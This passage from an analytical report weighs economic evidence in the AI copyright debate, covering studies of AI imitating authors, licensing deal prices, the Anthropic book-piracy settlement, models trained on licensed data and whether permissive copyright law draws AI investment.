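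Economic research has moved fastest on **competition from new outputs**. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and AI models to imitate 50 award-winning authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Experts and ordinary readers then compared the excerpts without knowing who or what had written them.

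When the models worked from instructions and examples alone, the experts strongly preferred the human writing. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on each author's complete works. After that, the experts preferred the AI text, strongly for style (an odds ratio of about 8, where 1 means no preference) and less strongly for quality (about 1.9). The median cost was $81 per author.

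That is good evidence that training on an author's books can produce a substitute for her style. It is weaker evidence that general training can do the same, because the ordinary models lost. Those were 2025 models, though, and newer ones may write better. The test also used 450-word excerpts, while readers buy whole novels.

*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) examined nearly 1.4 million job posts on a freelance platform. After ChatGPT came out, posts for writing, coding and similar work fell 21% relative to posts for work that AI could not easily do. Posts for image creation fell 17% after image generators appeared. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studied an online image marketplace that began accepting AI-generated work. The number of images for sale rose sharply, the number made without AI fell, and buyers gained from the wider choice.

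The evidence on music is more mixed. CISAC commissioned a forecast in 2024 that put 24% of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028. Yet Universal Music told investors in March 2026 that it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue". Anthropic quotes that remark in the lyrics case, according to PayAuthors. CISAC lobbies for payment and Universal wants to reassure shareholders, so each had a reason to say what it did. The streaming service Deezer reported in November 2025 that fully AI-generated tracks made up 34% of its daily uploads but only about 0.5% of streams, and that most of those streams were fraudulent.

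These studies estimate how AI affects creative work, but none isolates the effect of copying particular works to train it, which is what a fair use case depends on. A romance novelist loses readers to machine-written romances whether or not her own books were in the training data. Comparing sales of books that were in the data with sales of similar books that were not would detect direct substitution but miss dilution, because dilution affects both groups. Sag makes the legal version of this point, calling individual rights "a poor fit" for a speculative collective harm.

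A better test would be to train one model on everything and another on only licensed and public domain text, then compare how well their output sells. If the second model competed with human novelists almost as well as the first, the unlicensed books would have caused little of the damage and been of little use to the developer.

### Can licensing work at scale?

Developers say that nobody can license the internet, while rightsholders point to existing deals. The Copyright Alliance brief cites nine announcements, from the Associated Press's 2023 agreement with OpenAI to one between Princeton University Press and the licensing company Cashmere in August 2026. The others include Amazon's deal with the *New York Times*, Perplexity's with Getty Images, and Stability AI's with Universal and Warner.

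All nine deals involve organisations with large catalogues, and some have little to do with training. Getty's, for example, lets Perplexity show Getty pictures in search answers. In December 2025 Disney agreed to let OpenAI use its characters in the video generator Sora, but it also agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, according to PYMNTS. Because of that investment, the deal doesn't show what a developer would pay for a licence.

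Most contracts are confidential, and the sums below come from press reports. They are enough to show how far prices vary.

| Deal | Reported price | Material |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI, 2024 | More than $250 million over five years | Current and archived journalism |
| *New York Times* and Amazon, 2025 | $20–25 million a year | News, recipes and sports coverage, for training and display |
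| HarperCollins and Microsoft, 2024 | $5,000 per book for three years | Selected older non-fiction, with authors' consent |
| Reddit and Google, 2024 | About $60 million a year | Users' posts |

The HarperCollins deal is the most useful because it sets a price per book and covers training. At $5,000 each, licensing 500,000 books would cost $2.5 billion, a serious expense for a large developer and more than most start-ups could pay. Applying that price to all the text used to train Llama 3 would give a far higher figure. A book of 100,000 words contains roughly 130,000 tokens, so the model's training set of 15 trillion tokens equals about 115 million such books, which would cost around $580 billion. No company could pay that, but nobody would charge book prices for the forum posts and shop listings in the training set.

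People often cite the Anthropic settlement as another price. After Alsup refused to excuse the pirated library, the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, the largest known copyright payout in US history, according to The Law Reporters' *AI Copyright Battles Enter Pivotal Year as US Courts Weigh ‘Fair Use’* (2026). Mills reports that the settlement received approval in July 2026. The familiar figure of $3,000 a book is $1.5 billion divided by 500,000. The list of eligible works had 482,460 titles, so the amount before lawyers' fees is $3,109 a title, or about $1,550 each for an author and a trade publisher who split the money equally, as the default terms provide.

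Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. Most did not qualify, because they were duplicates or nobody had registered the book with the Copyright Office in time. The payment comes to about $214 for each copy downloaded.

The $3,000 settles claims over piracy, not training. Alsup had already ruled that training on the books was fair use, so the authors had no training claim to settle unless they won an appeal. The settlement covers past conduct, gives Anthropic no licence for future training and does not release claims over Claude's output. It also requires the company to destroy the pirated files.

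The settlement reflects what Anthropic risked at trial. The legal minimum of $750 a work would have come to about $360 million, and the maximum for wilful infringement to more than $72 billion. The authors got roughly four times the minimum. If Alsup was right, the lawful cost of training on a book is the price of one copy. At $20 each, the 482,460 titles would have cost under $10 million, plus the scanning. Anthropic paid far more because it hadn't bought the books. Authors who want a share of the value of AI find his ruling unhelpful because it would let companies train on a book for the price of a single copy.

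The settlement shows that one payment scheme can reach the owners of nearly half a million books. Anthropic could afford it, having raised $13 billion from investors the same week it announced the deal. But unlike a voluntary market, the court process covered every eligible owner who did not opt out and could identify the works from registration records. There is no similar register of web pages.

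Researchers have also studied how much developers need the disputed material. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text and two models trained on it. The models performed about as well as Meta's first two generations of Llama at the same size and with a similar amount of computing. So a developer can build a working model without unlicensed books or news, but the Llama models used for comparison were small and date from 2023.

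An opt-out harms model performance much less. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with and without websites that opt out of crawling. General knowledge barely declined, but performance fell in specialised fields such as biomedicine when the training data also excluded major publishers. Switzerland's public universities then trained a much larger model, Apertus, on 15 trillion tokens, the same order of magnitude as Llama 3's data, after removing sites that had opted out. Apertus is not among the world's strongest models, but that may be due more to its budget than to the missing websites.

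The two sides are therefore often arguing about different things. Licensing through collecting societies could probably cover most published books, but Sag is right that it cannot work for the open web. A developer could supply the missing evidence by trying to train a leading model on licensed books and news, plus the parts of the web that had not opted out. That would still leave open how much the books and news added, and so what they were worth.

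### Do permissive laws attract AI investment?

Technology companies tell governments that restrictive copyright rules will drive AI development to other countries. Creators' groups reply, as many did in Australia, that companies choose sites for other reasons and use the prospect of investment to bargain over the rules.

National totals do not show a simple link between permissive copyright law and AI investment. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put private AI investment in 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain. Britain came third although it has no exception for commercial text and data mining. Japan, which has the most permissive statute in the G20, came well behind, as did EU countries with an opt-out rule. But this comparison cannot show that copyright is irrelevant, because Britain also has Google DeepMind, strong universities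 and a large venture capital industry, and it might have attracted more investment with a looser law.

Careful studies of related questions do find effects. *Copyright's Impact on Data Mining in Academic Research* (Handke, Guibault and Vallbé, 2021) compared published research across dozens of countries and found that data mining made up a smaller share of research where academics needed the rightsholder's consent. University researchers have small budgets and cannot easily move abroad, so the law may affect them more than it affects OpenAI.

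The closest evidence on investment comes from cloud computing, before the AI boom. In 2008 an American appeals court ruled that a cable company could let customers record programmes on the company's servers without infringing copyright, which reduced the legal risk for cloud storage. The Harvard economist Josh Lerner (2011) compared venture capital for cloud computing in the United States and Europe before and after the ruling. He estimated that the ruling led to between $728 million and $1.3 billion of extra investment in American cloud computing companies over two and a half years.

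This design is better than comparing national totals because it tracks a change over time and uses Europe as a control. Its result supports the idea that investors respond to copyright risk. But the estimate assumes that American and European cloud investment would otherwise have moved together, during a period when the financial crisis hit both and Amazon was building its cloud business in the United States.

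Singapore is the nearest precedent for what Lutnick asked of the G20, since it adopted an American-style fair use law in 2005. *The Economic Value of Fair Use in Copyright Law* (Ghafele and Gibert, 2012) found that industries making technology for private copying grew by about 10% a year afterwards, compared with 2% before. But digital music players and smartphones spread around the world in the same years, and a single law change in one small country is not enough to separate the law's effect from theirs.

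AI makes the problem harder, because a training site has other costs that are much larger than most licence fees. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours, so a difference of two cents per kilowatt-hour between two countries changes its annual electricity bill by $17.5 million, nearly as much as Amazon reportedly pays the *New York Times*. For a one-gigawatt site, the difference is $175 million. Access to advanced chips, permission to connect to the grid and a supply of engineers matter at least as much, and governments often improve several of these at once when they try to attract the industry.

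The timing of the copyright exceptions also makes their effect on AI investment hard to measure. Japan's took effect in 2019, EU countries had to apply theirs by 2021, and Singapore added a specific one for computer analysis that year. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so any study that compares AI investment before and after those laws will mostly measure the boom that followed.

A convincing study would count training runs and the jobs attached to them, and leave out data centres that only run finished models. It would follow countries that changed their copyright rules but not their energy or chip policies, and compare them with similar countries that changed none of these. It would also have to show whether a permissive law creates new activity or only moves it from a neighbouring country.
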